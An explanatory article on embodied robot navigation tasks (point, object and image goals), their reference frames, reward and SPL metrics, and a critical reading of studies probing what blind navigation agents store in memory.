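# Point, object and image goals in embodied navigation: reference frames, internal maps and failures

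## The three tasks, the agents and the measures of success

Embodied navigation is the problem of getting a real or simulated robot to a goal inside a building using only its own sensors. In most research, an agent controls the robot. The agent is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in sensor readings and picks one small movement at a time. It starts without a map, and in the standard tests it has not been trained in the building. Its goal is given in one of three forms: the coordinates of a place, the name of a kind of object, or a picture.

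The three kinds of goal require quite different work from an agent in an unfamiliar building, though they would be nearly interchangeable for a person at home. Coordinates give the agent a direction and a distance, but no information about the walls in between. If the goal is the word "chair", the agent has to search because it has no direction to follow. A picture specifies one particular place or thing, but the agent can get a direction from it only by comparing it with the current camera view, and only once the two views have something in common.

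### What counts as reaching the goal

Most of the vocabulary goes back to *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which presented a working group's recommendations. It sorted goals into points, objects of a given category, and areas such as a kitchen. It treated a picture as a way to specify a goal, not as a separate kind of goal, so a picture could stand for a point or an object. The image task later split into these two versions.

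The group also insisted that the agent have a dedicated action to signal that it has finished. Some earlier tests counted a success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal, even if it was wandering past by accident. All the tasks below use a stop action, and an episode (one attempt at the task) fails if the agent never takes it.

**PointGoal navigation (PointNav)** gives the agent the coordinates of its goal, such as 5 m ahead and 2 m to the left. This would be trivial in an empty room. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, set the rules that most later work follows. The agent has 500 actions and must stop within 0.2 m of the goal, measured along the walkable route so that a spot just behind a wall does not count as near. The 2018 recommendation was looser, at twice the agent's body width. Savva and colleagues also noted that papers differed on whether the agent received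 the coordinates once, at the start, or at every step. They chose to give them once, so the two versions differ only in whether the agent has an idealised GPS+Compass sensor. This sensor reports the agent's position and heading relative to its start, which the agent can use to work out where the goal now lies.

**ObjectGoal navigation (ObjectNav)** gives the agent a category label, and any instance of that category is a valid goal. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) reported a second working group's consensus on when the search succeeds. The agent must issue the stop action at a position its body can occupy, close to the object's surface (with 1 m suggested as an initial threshold), and with the object in view. A lenient variant of the last condition, "oracle visibility", requires only that the object would be visible if the camera were turned toward it, so an agent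 facing away from the object can still succeed. The Habitat 2020 challenge, a public competition with 21 object categories, used the lenient variant.

ObjectNav agents normally have a GPS+Compass sensor too, but it gives only the agent's position relative to its start and no information about the goal.

**ImageGoal navigation (ImageNav)** is the least standardised of the three tasks. In the usual version, the simulator takes a picture at a random spot with a camera identical to the agent's, and the agent must reach that spot. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) requires the agent to stop within 1 m of the spot and allows 1,000 steps. *RSRNav* (2025) allows 500 steps, and *RoamFlow* (2026) also requires the agent to finish facing within 30° of the direction in which the picture was taken. Success rates from different ImageNav papers are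 therefore often not directly comparable.

Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, criticized the ordinary image-goal task on two grounds. Its pictures are taken from random spots, so they often show a bare wall or a stretch of hallway, which may not identify any place. They are also taken with the robot's camera from the robot's height, unlike a picture a person would take of a desk they want the robot to find. In the instance version, the picture shows one particular object, and the camera's height and field of view vary independently of the agent's. The agent has to reach the object, not the spot where the picture was taken. If the picture shows a bed, stopping at a different bed is a failure, though it would be a success in ObjectNav.

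| Task and source of the rules | Goal | Other inputs | Actions besides stop | A successful stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav, Savva and colleagues | Coordinates | GPS+Compass; colour image, depth image, both or neither | Forward 0.25 m, turn 10° | Within 0.2 m of the point |
| ObjectNav, Batra and colleagues (2020 challenge) | Category label | GPS+Compass, colour and depth images | Forward 0.25 m, turn 30°, look up or down 30° | Within 0.1 m of a viewpoint that lies at most 1 m from any instance |
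| ImageNav, Monaci and colleagues | Picture from a camera like the agent's | Colour image | Forward 0.25 m, turn 10° | Within 1 m of where the picture was taken |
| Instance ImageNav, Krantz and colleagues | Picture of one object from an unrelated camera | GPS+Compass, colour and depth images | Forward 0.25 m, turn 30° | Within 0.1 m of a viewpoint that lies at most 1 m from that object |

The ordinary ImageNav agent in the table has no position sensor, whereas the instance version supplies one, an important difference that is easy to overlook.

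### Simulators and buildings

Nearly all training happens in simulation. Habitat, a simulator by Savva and colleagues, renders scanned interiors at thousands of frames per second, which makes billions of training steps practical. AI2-THOR provides artist-designed rooms in which objects can move and change state. RoboTHOR, a related platform, has physical copies of some of its simulated apartments for robot trials.

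The buildings come from separate datasets. Gibson contains scans of 572 buildings. Matterport3D has only 90, but they tend to be larger and include offices and churches as well as homes. Habitat-Matterport3D (HM3D) was the largest public collection of photorealistic interiors with labelled objects when Krantz and colleagues chose it. Replica has 18 finely detailed scenes, according to the survey *Deep Learning for Embodied Visual Navigation Research* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021).

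When a simulated agent walks into a wall at an angle, the Habitat simulator can either stop it or let it slide along the surface, and this setting changes the task. Early work normally allowed sliding. Batra and colleagues switched it off for the 2020 challenge because agents had learned to exploit it and a real robot's bump sensor would stop the robot.

### The standard agent

The agents in this literature differ in detail and share a skeleton. An image encoder compresses the current camera frame into a list of numbers, and a goal encoder does the same for the goal. A recurrent network combines both with the previous action and with its own previous state. A final layer turns the result into a probability for each action. In symbols, with oₜ for the observation at step t, g for the goal and aₜ₋₁ for the last action:

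hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, g, aₜ₋₁), and the agent draws aₜ from π(hₜ)

The vector hₜ is the hidden state, or memory, and it is the agent's only record of the episode. A dead end 200 steps ago can affect the next turn only if hₜ contains some information about it.

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) built a widely copied point-goal agent on this plan. Its image encoder is a ResNet, a common type of vision network. Its memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the state keeps. The LSTM has two layers of 512 units each. At every step, the software recomputes the goal's coordinates from GPS+Compass and gives them to the agent.

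Agents for the other tasks differ mainly in the goal encoder. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (Ye, Batra and colleagues, 2021) represents each object category by a learned list of 32 numbers. The baseline of Krantz and colleagues runs the goal picture through a separate vision network and joins the result to the other inputs just before the LSTM. Monaci and colleagues treat comparing the goal picture with the camera view as the central design problem, and write the two encoders as a single function of both images. An agent without vision omits only the image encoder.

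### Training by reward, and what the reward gives away

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, the simulator returns a numerical reward after each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total reward. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It collects a batch of experience and compares the reward that followed each action with the network's forecast. Actions followed by more reward than forecast become more probable, and the others become less so. PPO clips the adjustment so that no single update changes the behaviour much. DD-PPO runs PPO on many processors at once.

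Success alone would be a very sparse signal, because an untrained agent almost never stops in the right place. So researchers also pay the agent for getting closer. In the version of Savva and colleagues, with dₜ for the shortest walkable distance to the goal in metres, each step earns

rₜ = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ − 0.01

with a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal. A 0.25 m step along the shortest route earns 0.24, and a turn on the spot costs 0.01. Over a whole episode the distance terms cancel in pairs and leave only the starting distance minus the final one, whatever route the agent took. What makes a detour costly is the small charge per step, together with the discount that the algorithm applies to later rewards. Wijmans and colleagues tied their DD-PPO agent's final bonus to path efficiency as well.

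The simulator needs the full floor plan and the goal's true location to compute dₜ. If the only door lies behind the agent, walking away from the goal towards that door earns a positive reward. The agent never receives this information as an input, but the reward computed from it affects every training update. The agent gets no reward at test time.

The reward depends on the goal's location even when the agent gets only a picture. Monaci and colleagues reward progress along the true shortest path, and so does *Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Image-Goal Navigation* (2021), whose agent gets neither position nor depth. *REGNav* (2025) also rewards turning towards the heading of the goal view. In ObjectNav, Ye and colleagues describe the earlier end-to-end baseline as rewarded for approaching a goal, which again requires a location that the category label does not contain. Their own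 agent is an exception, because it was rewarded for success and for entering parts of the building it had not yet visited. A claim that an agent learned to find directions "from reward alone" can therefore be true even when the reward was calculated from the goal's location.

PPO trains the network to predict its future reward, usually from the same recurrent output that selects the actions. Under the formula above, much of that future reward is the distance still to cover. Training therefore encourages the network fairly directly to store the distance to the goal in its memory, so finding it there is less surprising than finding, for example, the layout of rooms off the route.

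### Success and SPL

Success is the share of episodes in which the agent stops where it should. It ignores how long the agent took, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a companion measure, success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent travelled. If the shortest path is 10 m and the agent succeeds after 16 m, the episode scores 10/16 = 0.625. If the agent travels 16 m but stops in the wrong place, the episode scores 0.

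The denominator uses the maximum because an agent can succeed by stopping slightly short of the goal. If the goal is 10 m away and the tolerance is 0.2 m, a successful trip can be 9.85 m long, which would otherwise score above 1. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) prints min instead of max in the formula, which must be a slip. With min, the 16 m trip would score 10/10 = 1, and no successful trip could score less than 1. Average SPL could then not fall below the success rate, but the paper reports an SPL of 62.9% and a success rate of 95.1%.

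An SPL figure on its own is ambiguous. A score of 0.5 can mean that an agent takes perfect routes but fails half the time, or that it always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary. Batra and colleagues list other weaknesses. An agent that crosses 30 m of building and stops just outside the permitted zone scores 0, the same as one that never moves. Turning on the spot doesn't lower the score, so an agent can spin round at every junction to look about. Small deviations also lower the score more on short routes than on long ones, which makes SPL a poor basis for comparing datasets.

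In ObjectNav, Batra and colleagues measure the shortest path from the start to the nearest instance of the target object. An agent that starts 3 m from a chair it has not seen and walks 12 m to a different one succeeds with an SPL of 0.25. This measure compares the agent's path with one that requires knowing where the nearest chair is, so a low ObjectNav SPL partly reflects the distance walked while searching. A lower SPL in ObjectNav than in PointNav therefore should not be read as a sign of clumsier navigation.

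### Looking inside a trained agent

Researchers can rarely tell from behaviour alone what an agent has stored, so they most often use a decoder, also called a probe. They freeze the agent, record its hidden state over many episodes, and train a separate small model, the decoder, to predict a property from that state, such as the distance to the goal, whether the last step hit a wall, or the floor plan. They then test the decoder in buildings that neither it nor the agent has seen. If it predicts better than chance, the hidden state contains information about that property in a form that this kind of decoder can extract.

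But a decoder can score well for uninteresting reasons. The quantity it recovers may already be an input. GPS+Compass, for example, feeds the agent's position into the network at every step, so recovering the current position from the network's state proves little. A powerful decoder may also draw a plausible corridor from very little evidence because it was trained on thousands of floor plans.

An untrained-network control deals with part of this. In their work on blind agents, Wijmans and colleagues took a network of the same design with random weights and ran it along the trained agent's path, so that it received the same readings. A random recurrent network still mixes recent inputs into its state, and a decoder can recover some of them. Any information decoded from the trained agent's memory beyond that level is due to learning, but the control cannot show whether the agent uses it.

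In a typical point-goal agent, one linear layer turns a vector of 512 numbers into scores for four actions, so the scores at any step depend on at most four independent directions in the 512-dimensional space. A change to the vector orthogonal to those directions does not affect the current choice, and it can affect later choices only if the recurrent update carries it into a direction that affects the scores. A decoder can find information along any direction, so it may find information that the agent does not use to choose its actions.

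A probe agent is a second navigation agent that starts with the first agent's final memory. The natural control is an identical agent whose memory starts as zeros. If the probe agent takes shorter trips than the control, the first agent's memory contains information that can guide movement, which a decoder alone does not show. But the probe agent was trained to use that memory, so the result does not establish that the first agent relied on the same information.

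That requires intervening on the agent itself. In a unit ablation, researchers hold selected units at zero, or at their average value, while the agent navigates, and measure success and SPL again. If performance falls further than it does when they ablate the same number of random units, the selected units contribute to the behaviour. However, a network may keep the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing. Holding units at a fixed value can also push the network into states that never occurred in training, and performance then drops for reasons unrelated to what the units encoded. Even when a drop correctly identifies units that matter, it doesn't show what information they carry, so the stronger studies combine ablation with a decoder.

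## The reference frame each kind of goal implies

A frame of reference is the origin and axes that give a set of coordinates its meaning. The goal's frame mostly determines, before any training, whether an agent receives the goal's direction as an input or has to work it out.

An egocentric frame is centred on the agent's current position and aligned with its heading, so it moves and turns with the agent. The start frame is fixed at the agent's position and heading when the episode began. A global frame is fixed to the building and is the same in every episode.

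### Converting a point goal

Let the x-axis of the start frame point straight ahead of the agent's first position and the y-axis to its left, and count left turns as positive. The goal is at g₀, and the agent has since moved to position p and heading θ. The displacement from agent to goal is g₀ − p, but its axes are still those of the start. Rotating it by −θ gives the goal as the agent now faces it:

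g = R(−θ)(g₀ − p)

Written out, with g₀ − p = (Δx, Δy), this is

ahead = Δx cos θ + Δy sin θ

left = −Δx sin θ + Δy cos θ

Suppose the goal is 5 m ahead and 2 m to the left. At the first step p and θ are both zero, so the two frames coincide and g is simply (5, 2). The agent then walks 3 m forward and turns 90° left. Now g₀ − p = (2, 2), and the formula gives 2 m ahead and −2 m left, which means 2 m to the right. The straight-line distance is √8, or 2.83 m. The goal hasn't moved, but an agent that kept steering by the original "ahead and to the left" would now walk away from it. (Sign conventions vary. Wijmans and colleagues describe the second coordinate as metres to the right, which flips some of the signs above.)

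The conversion is sensitive to heading. If the agent's estimate of θ is wrong by an angle ε, the estimated goal rotates around the agent and shifts by 2d sin(ε/2), where d is the distance to the goal. For an error of 10° at 2.83 m, the shift is 0.49 m, more than twice the 0.2 m stopping radius. In the usual point-goal setup, a single turn action is 10°, so miscounting one turn causes this error. A 10° error shifts the goal by more than the stopping radius whenever the goal is more than about 1.15 m away.

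Whether the agent then misses the goal depends on how it gets its position. The distance |g₀ − p| doesn't depend on θ. An agent with an exact position sensor and a compass that is 10° off will set out in the wrong direction, but it can recompute at each step, curve towards the goal and stop in the right place. If an agent instead tracks its position from its own movements, the wrong heading also corrupts its estimate of p. It walks 2.83 m in a direction that is 10° off, calculates that it has arrived, and stops 0.49 m from the goal.

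A global frame would need the same arithmetic, but the point (12, 4) would be the same spot in every episode, so an agent trained in one building could memorise the route to it. Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents with global coordinates, each in a single building. The agents learned the shortest paths there and had 100% success, but had 0% success in a new building. Start-frame coordinates prevent this memorisation for an agent that cannot see, because each episode begins from a new random position and heading, so the same coordinates refer to a different place each time.

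### Static and dynamic goals

A static point goal, g₀, stays fixed for the whole episode, while the software recomputes a dynamic point goal, g, at every step. The two are identical until the agent moves.

Savva and colleagues point out that the difference can disappear if every action has exactly its intended effect, because the agent can then add up its own turns and steps to work out g from g₀ without a position sensor. They suggest that this is why several earlier papers supplied the dynamic goal. But after the first collision, adding up actions gives the wrong position even in a simulator with no noise, because an agent that walks into a wall may move only part of the intended 0.25 m or slide sideways. If the agent counts one fully blocked step as a normal one, its position estimate is off by 0.25 m, which already exceeds the stopping radius.

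They chose the static version because no real task comes with an oracle for the goal's current coordinates. The first Habitat challenge, in 2019, nevertheless updated the goal's coordinates continuously. Its organizers planned to give later entrants only the fixed coordinates, because GPS is imprecise indoors and position estimates from camera images can be noisy. Anderson and colleagues had already asked authors to state when a method assumes perfect odometry (the agent's measurement of its own movement) or GPS.

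Habitat has a sensor for each version. According to its documentation, `PointGoalWithGPSCompassSensor` gives the goal's position "in the frame of reference of the robot", which makes it the dynamic goal. Its default output is polar (a distance and an angle), according to Habitat's *PointGoalWithGPSCompassSensorConfig class*. The plain `PointGoalSensor` is the static one. Habitat's one-line description of it does not mention a frame, but according to a note by Erik Wijmans, a change to the Habitat code renamed the old `StaticPointGoalSensor` to `PointGoalSensor` and gave the old `PointGoalSensor` its present longer name. `PointGoalSensor` therefore means a dynamic goal in code written before the change and a static one in code written after it. Wijmans added that the dynamic reading is fairly easy to compute from the static goal, the GPS and the compass, which is the computation in the formula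 above.

A programmer can easily convert a goal from the start frame to the agent's current frame, but a network has to learn the conversion from reward. The formula multiplies one set of inputs by the sine and cosine of another, which a single linear layer cannot do. Not all published PointNav agents face this problem. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues do, because they receive the goal in the start frame, with their position and heading as separate inputs. They also receive the distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 m, because without it they did not learn to stop reliably. The point-goal agents in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) receive the target's current distance and direction, so they have no conversion to learn. If a decoder recovers the goal's direction from the blind agents' memory, it shows that they computed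 that direction. The same result in the other agents shows only that the recurrent state retained an input, as Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge.

A dynamic goal also carries information about the agent's own movement. Rearranging the formula gives p = g₀ − R(θ)g, so an agent that remembers its first goal reading and has kept count of its turns can calculate its position relative to its starting point without a GPS input. It can also detect collisions, because if a forward step leaves the goal's coordinates unchanged, the agent must have hit something.

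One of the hand-written baselines of Savva and colleagues gives an idea of how well an agent can navigate from the goal's coordinates alone, without any information about walls. It turns towards the goal whenever it is more than 15° off course, otherwise walks forward, and stops within 0.2 m of the goal. It succeeded in 23% of episodes in the Gibson buildings and 12% in the larger Matterport3D ones. These figures depend on the choice of episodes, and the researchers had deliberately cut the share of nearly straight routes in Gibson from 37% to 10%. In the remaining episodes, the agent knows where the goal is but still has to find a way around obstacles.

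### A category has no location

An object goal cannot be put into the formula because it provides no g₀ to subtract p from. Habitat's object-goal sensor returns a category ID, such as the number for "chair", which has no reference frame. GPS+Compass still supplies p and θ, which can help the agent avoid searching the same room twice.

The agent has general knowledge instead. Anderson and colleagues note that it must draw on what a refrigerator looks like and where one may be found. This knowledge can help the agent choose between doorways, but it gives a direction only relative to things the agent has already seen, and that direction can be wrong.

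The situation changes when an instance comes into view. A depth camera measures how far away the object is, and the object's place in the image gives its bearing, so together they give g. The agent can then run the conversion backwards:

g₀ = p + R(θ)g

If the agent from the earlier example, standing at (3, 0) and facing left, locates a chair 2 m ahead and 2 m to its right, the chair is at (5, 2) in the start frame. From then on the task is close to PointNav, except that the agent supplied the coordinates itself. If a detour takes the chair out of view, the agent needs these stored coordinates, because without them it would have to find the chair again.

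The search may also end at a different chair, since any instance will do. So there is no single goal direction for a researcher to decode before the first sighting. The researcher can use the nearest chair as the target, but the agent may be heading for another one, so a decoder's failure on the nearest chair doesn't show that the agent represents no goal direction.

### A picture and the camera that took it

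A picture in the ordinary image-goal task does fix a place. The camera that took it stood at some position c with some heading φ, and together these are its pose. Relative to the agent, that pose is

(R(−θ)(c − p), φ − θ)

which is the point-goal formula with an angle added. But the agent receives neither c nor φ. It has to estimate the whole expression, the relative pose, by comparing the picture with what its own camera shows.

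The comparison works by finding the same physical points in both images. A table corner that appears on the left of one image and on the right of the other limits how the two cameras can be positioned relative to each other. Several such points together can determine the rotation and the direction of travel, but not the distance, because a room and a half-size model of it produce identical pairs of images if all the camera distances are also halved. To get a distance in metres, the agent needs a depth reading or some learned sense of how large furniture usually is.

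Comparing the current view with the goal image gives a direction only if the two overlap. At the start of an episode they usually don't, because the goal is in another room. Even an agent standing exactly where the picture was taken sees none of the pictured scene if its camera covers 90° and it faces the opposite way. When there is no overlap, the agent can compare the picture with views it remembers, which requires a memory of where each view was. It can also guess where the picture was taken, for example that a picture of a bath was taken in a bathroom, and search for that place as it would search for an object category.

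The instance version constrains the goal camera even less. In the benchmark of Krantz and colleagues, the camera can be on any side of the object, 0.5 to 2 m from its centre and 0.8 to 1.5 m high, with a horizontal field of view between 60° and 120°. The field of view changes how large things look, so an object 1.5 m away at 60° takes up about the same share of the picture's width as it would 0.5 m away at 120°. An agent that assumes the wrong field of view can therefore misjudge the goal camera's distance from the object by a factor of three. Habitat includes a sensor that reports the goal camera's field of view, but this sensor is not among the listed inputs of the benchmark's baseline agent.

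Here the agent must stop near the object in the picture, so the camera's pose is the wrong target even if the agent estimates it perfectly. If the picture shows a potted plant from 2 m away, an agent that stops where the camera stood is too far from the plant and fails.

*Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (Krantz, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) splits the task into exploring, recognising the object, locating it and moving to it. The robot explores by heading for the nearest edge of the area it has mapped. At each step, it uses existing networks to match distinctive points between the goal picture and its camera image. When the summed confidence of the matches passes a threshold, the system treats the object as found. It then keeps only the matched points on the object, since background points could lead the robot to stop in the wrong place, and uses the depth image to place them on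 its map. This step gives the goal coordinates for the first time and turns the search into navigation to a point.

### What one would expect to find in memory

The table below lists what we would expect a competent agent's memory to contain on this basis. These are only expectations, because geometry determines which information is available or missing, not what a network learns. Different internal quantities can support the same behaviour. An agent with a static goal might keep track of p and θ and apply the formula whenever it needs a direction, or it might store only the egocentric goal and update it after each movement by subtracting the step and undoing the turn. The two agents would take identical routes, but a decoder trained to recover the agent's position relative to the start might succeed only on the first. A network may also manage without a quantity that seems necessary in theory,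 for instance by following walls until the goal is close.

| Goal description | What it supplies at step 0 | What the agent must infer | What one would expect in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static point goal with GPS+Compass | Goal in the start frame; the agent's own pose, updated at every step | Current direction of the goal; walls and detours | Egocentric goal direction; blocked and open places |
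| Static point goal, no position sensor | Goal in the start frame | Its own movement, including the effect of collisions; then all of the above | Position and heading since the start, or an egocentric goal updated step by step |
| Dynamic point goal | Current distance and direction of the goal, updated at every step | Walls and detours | Goal distance and direction, as copies of the input; blocked and open places |
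| Object category | A label with no location | Where to search; whether an instance is in view; where that instance is | Places already visited; whether the target is visible; its location after a sighting |
| Picture from a camera like the agent's | The view from the goal pose, without the pose | Whether the current view overlaps the picture; the relative pose; its own movement if it has no position sensor | Places already visited; strength of the match; relative pose once the views overlap |
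| Picture of one object from an unrelated camera | The object's appearance from an unknown distance, height and angle | Whether a visible object is that one; where the object is, as opposed to the camera | Places already visited; identity of the object; its location after recognition |

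## Blind point-goal agents that build maps

An agent with a camera can steer for a doorway it sees, so it may navigate well while storing very little. A blind agent has to rely on what it has stored from earlier in the episode and on habits it learned in other buildings. Wijmans and colleagues removed vision for this reason. Their design also excludes the landmarks, smells and star patterns that complicate the question of whether animals build internal maps.

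The method works only for point goals. A blind agent can compare its position with the goal's coordinates, but it cannot tell whether an object it bumps into is a chair, and it has no view to compare with a goal image.

The findings first appeared in a doctoral dissertation, *Emergence of Intelligent Navigation Behavior in Embodied Agents from Massive-Scale Simulation* (Wijmans, 2022). The paper that followed won one of four outstanding paper awards at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, according to Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023). Wijmans told the university the results surprised him so much that he first suspected a mistake in the experiment.

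### The agent and its performance

The agent is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. At each step it receives the goal in the start frame, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and the capped near-goal distance described earlier. It has no camera, touch sensor or collision sensor.

The paper describes this as sensing only egomotion, the change in position and heading from one step to the next. But the software adds up those changes without error and gives the agent the total. The agent therefore always has its exact position and only has to work out what surrounds it.

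Training took about 2 billion steps in 411 Gibson and 72 Matterport3D buildings. It did not explicitly require a map, but the network had to predict a reward based on walkable distance, and storing some information about the layout would help it do so.

The test used 1,008 episodes in 18 Matterport3D buildings that the agent had never entered. The shortest routes ran from 1.2 to 30 m, and each was at least 10% longer than the straight line to the goal. The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9%. It had 2,000 steps per episode, four times the limit set by Savva and colleagues, which helps an agent that has to feel its way. The blind agent succeeded about as often as an earlier agent with a depth camera, which the paper quotes at 94.0% success and 83.0% SPL, but its routes were less efficient.

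Wijmans and colleagues assessed the blind agent's SPL of 62.9 by comparing it with the Bug algorithm, a classic hand-written method for a robot with only a position sensor. The robot heads for the goal until it hits a wall, follows the wall until it is past the obstacle, and then heads for the goal again. At each wall it must choose left or right, and a wrong choice can take it round most of a building. The researchers therefore used a "clairvoyant" Bug, with an oracle that always picked the better side. It reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46.0.

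The agent may have beaten the Bug without building a map. Training in 483 buildings could have taught it, for example, that a wall in a house usually has a door within a few metres. That knowledge would shorten its routes even if it kept no record of the building it was in.

### Following walls and detecting collisions

The trained agent follows walls too, staying close to one for most of each episode, even though its reward favours quick, direct routes. The researchers attribute this to the agent being able to find obstacles only by running into them and to every building being new to it.

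They tested the second part by removing the novelty, in the single-building experiment with global coordinates from the previous section. Wall-following did not develop in any of the three buildings they used. The agents averaged about 99% SPL during training but failed in any new building.

This experiment changed both the number of buildings and the reference frame, so it cannot separate their effects. An agent trained in one building with start-frame coordinates would probably also have failed in other buildings. It would also have had to discover by touch where in the building it had started. The result does show that wall-following develops when a blind LSTM agent cannot know the layout in advance, and is not simply how such an agent always moves.

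The other part of the explanation requires the agent to notice when it hits something. It can infer a collision from a forward step that moves it by an unusual amount, but only if it remembers its previous position. A linear decoder trained to predict from the agent's memory whether the last action had caused a collision was right 98% of the time in new buildings.

That memory consists of 3,072 numbers, two for each of the 1,536 LSTM units (an output and an internal cell value). A decoder that used only ten of these numbers still reached 96%. When the researchers plotted those ten values in two dimensions, the points fell into four clusters, one for collisions, one for free forward steps and two for turns.

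The paper calls these ten units "collision-detection neurons", which goes slightly beyond the evidence. It compares the decoder's score with the 50% expected from random guessing, but a decoder that always predicted "no collision" could score higher than that if collisions are the rarer event. The researchers also did not switch the units off to see whether the agent then lost its way along walls. The collision information is clearly present and unusually concentrated, but whether the agent uses these units to steer remains open.

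### How far back the memory reaches

Detecting a collision takes one step of memory. To find out how much more the agent uses, Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the last k observations. At every step, they reset the LSTM's state to zeros, fed it those k observations in order, and let it choose an action. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 m on average.

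The figure of 1,000 steps is approximate because the agent never trained with a shortened memory. Each time the memory is cut, the network receives inputs as if an episode had just begun in an unusual place. The hand-written goal follower in the previous section also has no memory, but it succeeded in 12% of Matterport3D episodes. The blind agent's near-zero score at k = 1 therefore probably reflects some disruption to the network as well as the loss of information.

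The researchers acknowledge this problem and trained new agents with a fixed memory length from the beginning. These did better than the original agent limited to the same number of steps of memory. Training with a memory of 128 steps takes 128 times as much computation, so they stopped at 256 steps. Those agents still did not match the agent with unlimited memory, although the researchers suspect that the training method held back the agents with longer memories.

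The levelling-off at 1,000 steps may also have a mundane cause, since a window of that length covers a typical episode from beginning to end and a longer one would add nothing. Even on the longest test route, 30 m, the agent would travel about 48 m at its average efficiency, which takes roughly 540 steps at the pace given above.

### Moving the memory into a second agent

An agent could use hundreds of steps of history without storing any layout, for instance by counting how often it had been blocked on each side. The paper's central experiment tests whether the memory contains information that would help another agent in the same building. The experiment is based on a 1973 study by Emil Menzel, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shorter routes to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

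The version with blind agents runs as follows:

1. The first agent travels from a start S to a target T in an unfamiliar building.
2. The researchers copy its final memory. If the agent failed to reach T, they drop the episode, which happened in about 5% of cases.
3. They place a probe agent at S and load the copied memory as its initial state. The probe agent has the same architecture and sensors, and it uses the first agent's coordinate system. It faces the way the first agent was facing when it stopped at T.
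4. The probe agent travels to T, and the researchers compute the SPL of this second trip alone.

The probe agent has its own weights. The researchers trained it with the same reward on many such second trips in the training buildings, leaving the first agent unchanged. They then tested both agents in buildings that neither had entered during training.

The probe agent's SPL was 85.0%, against 62.9% for the first agent. The paper compares this with the 84% of the best sighted agents and concludes that a blind agent's memories are "as valuable as having vision". The comparison overstates the value of the memories, because the first agent had already walked to the target and a sighted agent in the usual test has not.

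The 22-point gap also overstates what the memory contributes. In two controls, the probe agent started with either a memory of zeros or the memory of an untrained network that had followed the first agent's path. The controls performed alike, and the probe agent scored about 13 points higher in SPL and 4 points higher in success with the trained agent's memory than in either control. The controls must therefore have reached an SPL of around 72%, some 9 points above the first agent, without any useful memory.

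Part of those 9 points comes from selection, because the first agent's failed episodes count as zero in its SPL and the probe agent never attempts them. Excluding them would raise the first agent's score from 62.9 to about 66. The paper does not explain the remaining 6 points or so, but the starting heading may explain some of them. An ordinary episode starts with a random heading, while the probe agent starts with the first agent's final heading. Wijmans and colleagues consider that heading uninformative about which way to set off from S, but it may hint at how the last stretch of the route runs.

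Whatever the cause, the controls had the same advantage. They attempted the same episodes from the same headings after the same training, and differed only in the contents of the initial memory. So 13 points is the fair measure of how much the first agent's memory helps another agent, and it is still a large gain. The failure of the untrained network's memory also shows that simply passing the readings through an LSTM does not produce anything a second agent can use, and that the first agent had to learn to store useful information.

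### Shorter routes, and how the memory produces them

The 13-point gain could come from a memory of the route just walked, so the researchers also sent probe agents from T back to S. The memory helped equally in both directions, within the margin of error. This rules out a stored sequence of actions, since "forward, forward, left" is useless in reverse, but not a stored series of positions, which an agent can follow in either direction.

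The probe agents did more than retrace the first trip. In 216 episodes, the researchers marked by hand every excursion, a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop. They found at least one in 62% of the episodes, and the average excursion took 101 steps and covered 8.23 m. To see whether the probe agents skipped such loops, the researchers measured the average distance from each point on the first path to the nearest point on the second, then subtracted the average distance measured from the second path to the first. A loop that only the first agent walked raises the first average but not the second. The difference was 0.52 m with the trained agent's memory and 0.21 to 0.23 m with the two controls.

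Probe agents can cut out loops without knowing anything about unvisited space. To test for such knowledge, the researchers measured how far probe agents strayed from the first agent's path. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the probe agent's path lay on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path. On the return trip, the distance was 0.55 m. The researchers infer that the memory contains guesses about which untouched areas are open, which would let a probe agent cross a room diagonally where the first agent had followed two of its walls.

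That may be right, but 0.32 m is little more than one forward step, and the paper gives no such figure for the controls. An agent that remembered only a few positions along the route and walked straight from one to the next would also cut corners, usually without hitting anything in a furnished house. The average could include some long crossings of unexplored rooms, which would be much stronger evidence, but it could also come mostly from cutting corners.

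A further experiment shows that the memory contains usable distances and directions. Wijmans and colleagues set the probe agent's position and heading readings to zero, so it had only the transplanted memory and its own previous action. The agent had to work out its movements from its actions, including which steps a wall had blocked. They also changed the reward, partly because the probe agents otherwise had trouble learning to turn round for the trip back. On routes up to about 5 m, the probe agents often succeeded. The return trip was easier because an agent that has just arrived can make progress by turning round and walking forward.

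### Decoding a floor plan

The transplant shows that the memory is useful, but not what it contains. To examine its contents, the researchers trained a decoder to draw an occupancy map, a top-down grid marking free space, from the first agent's final memory. They scored the map only within 2.5 m of places the agent had visited, and only in buildings new to both the agent and the decoder.

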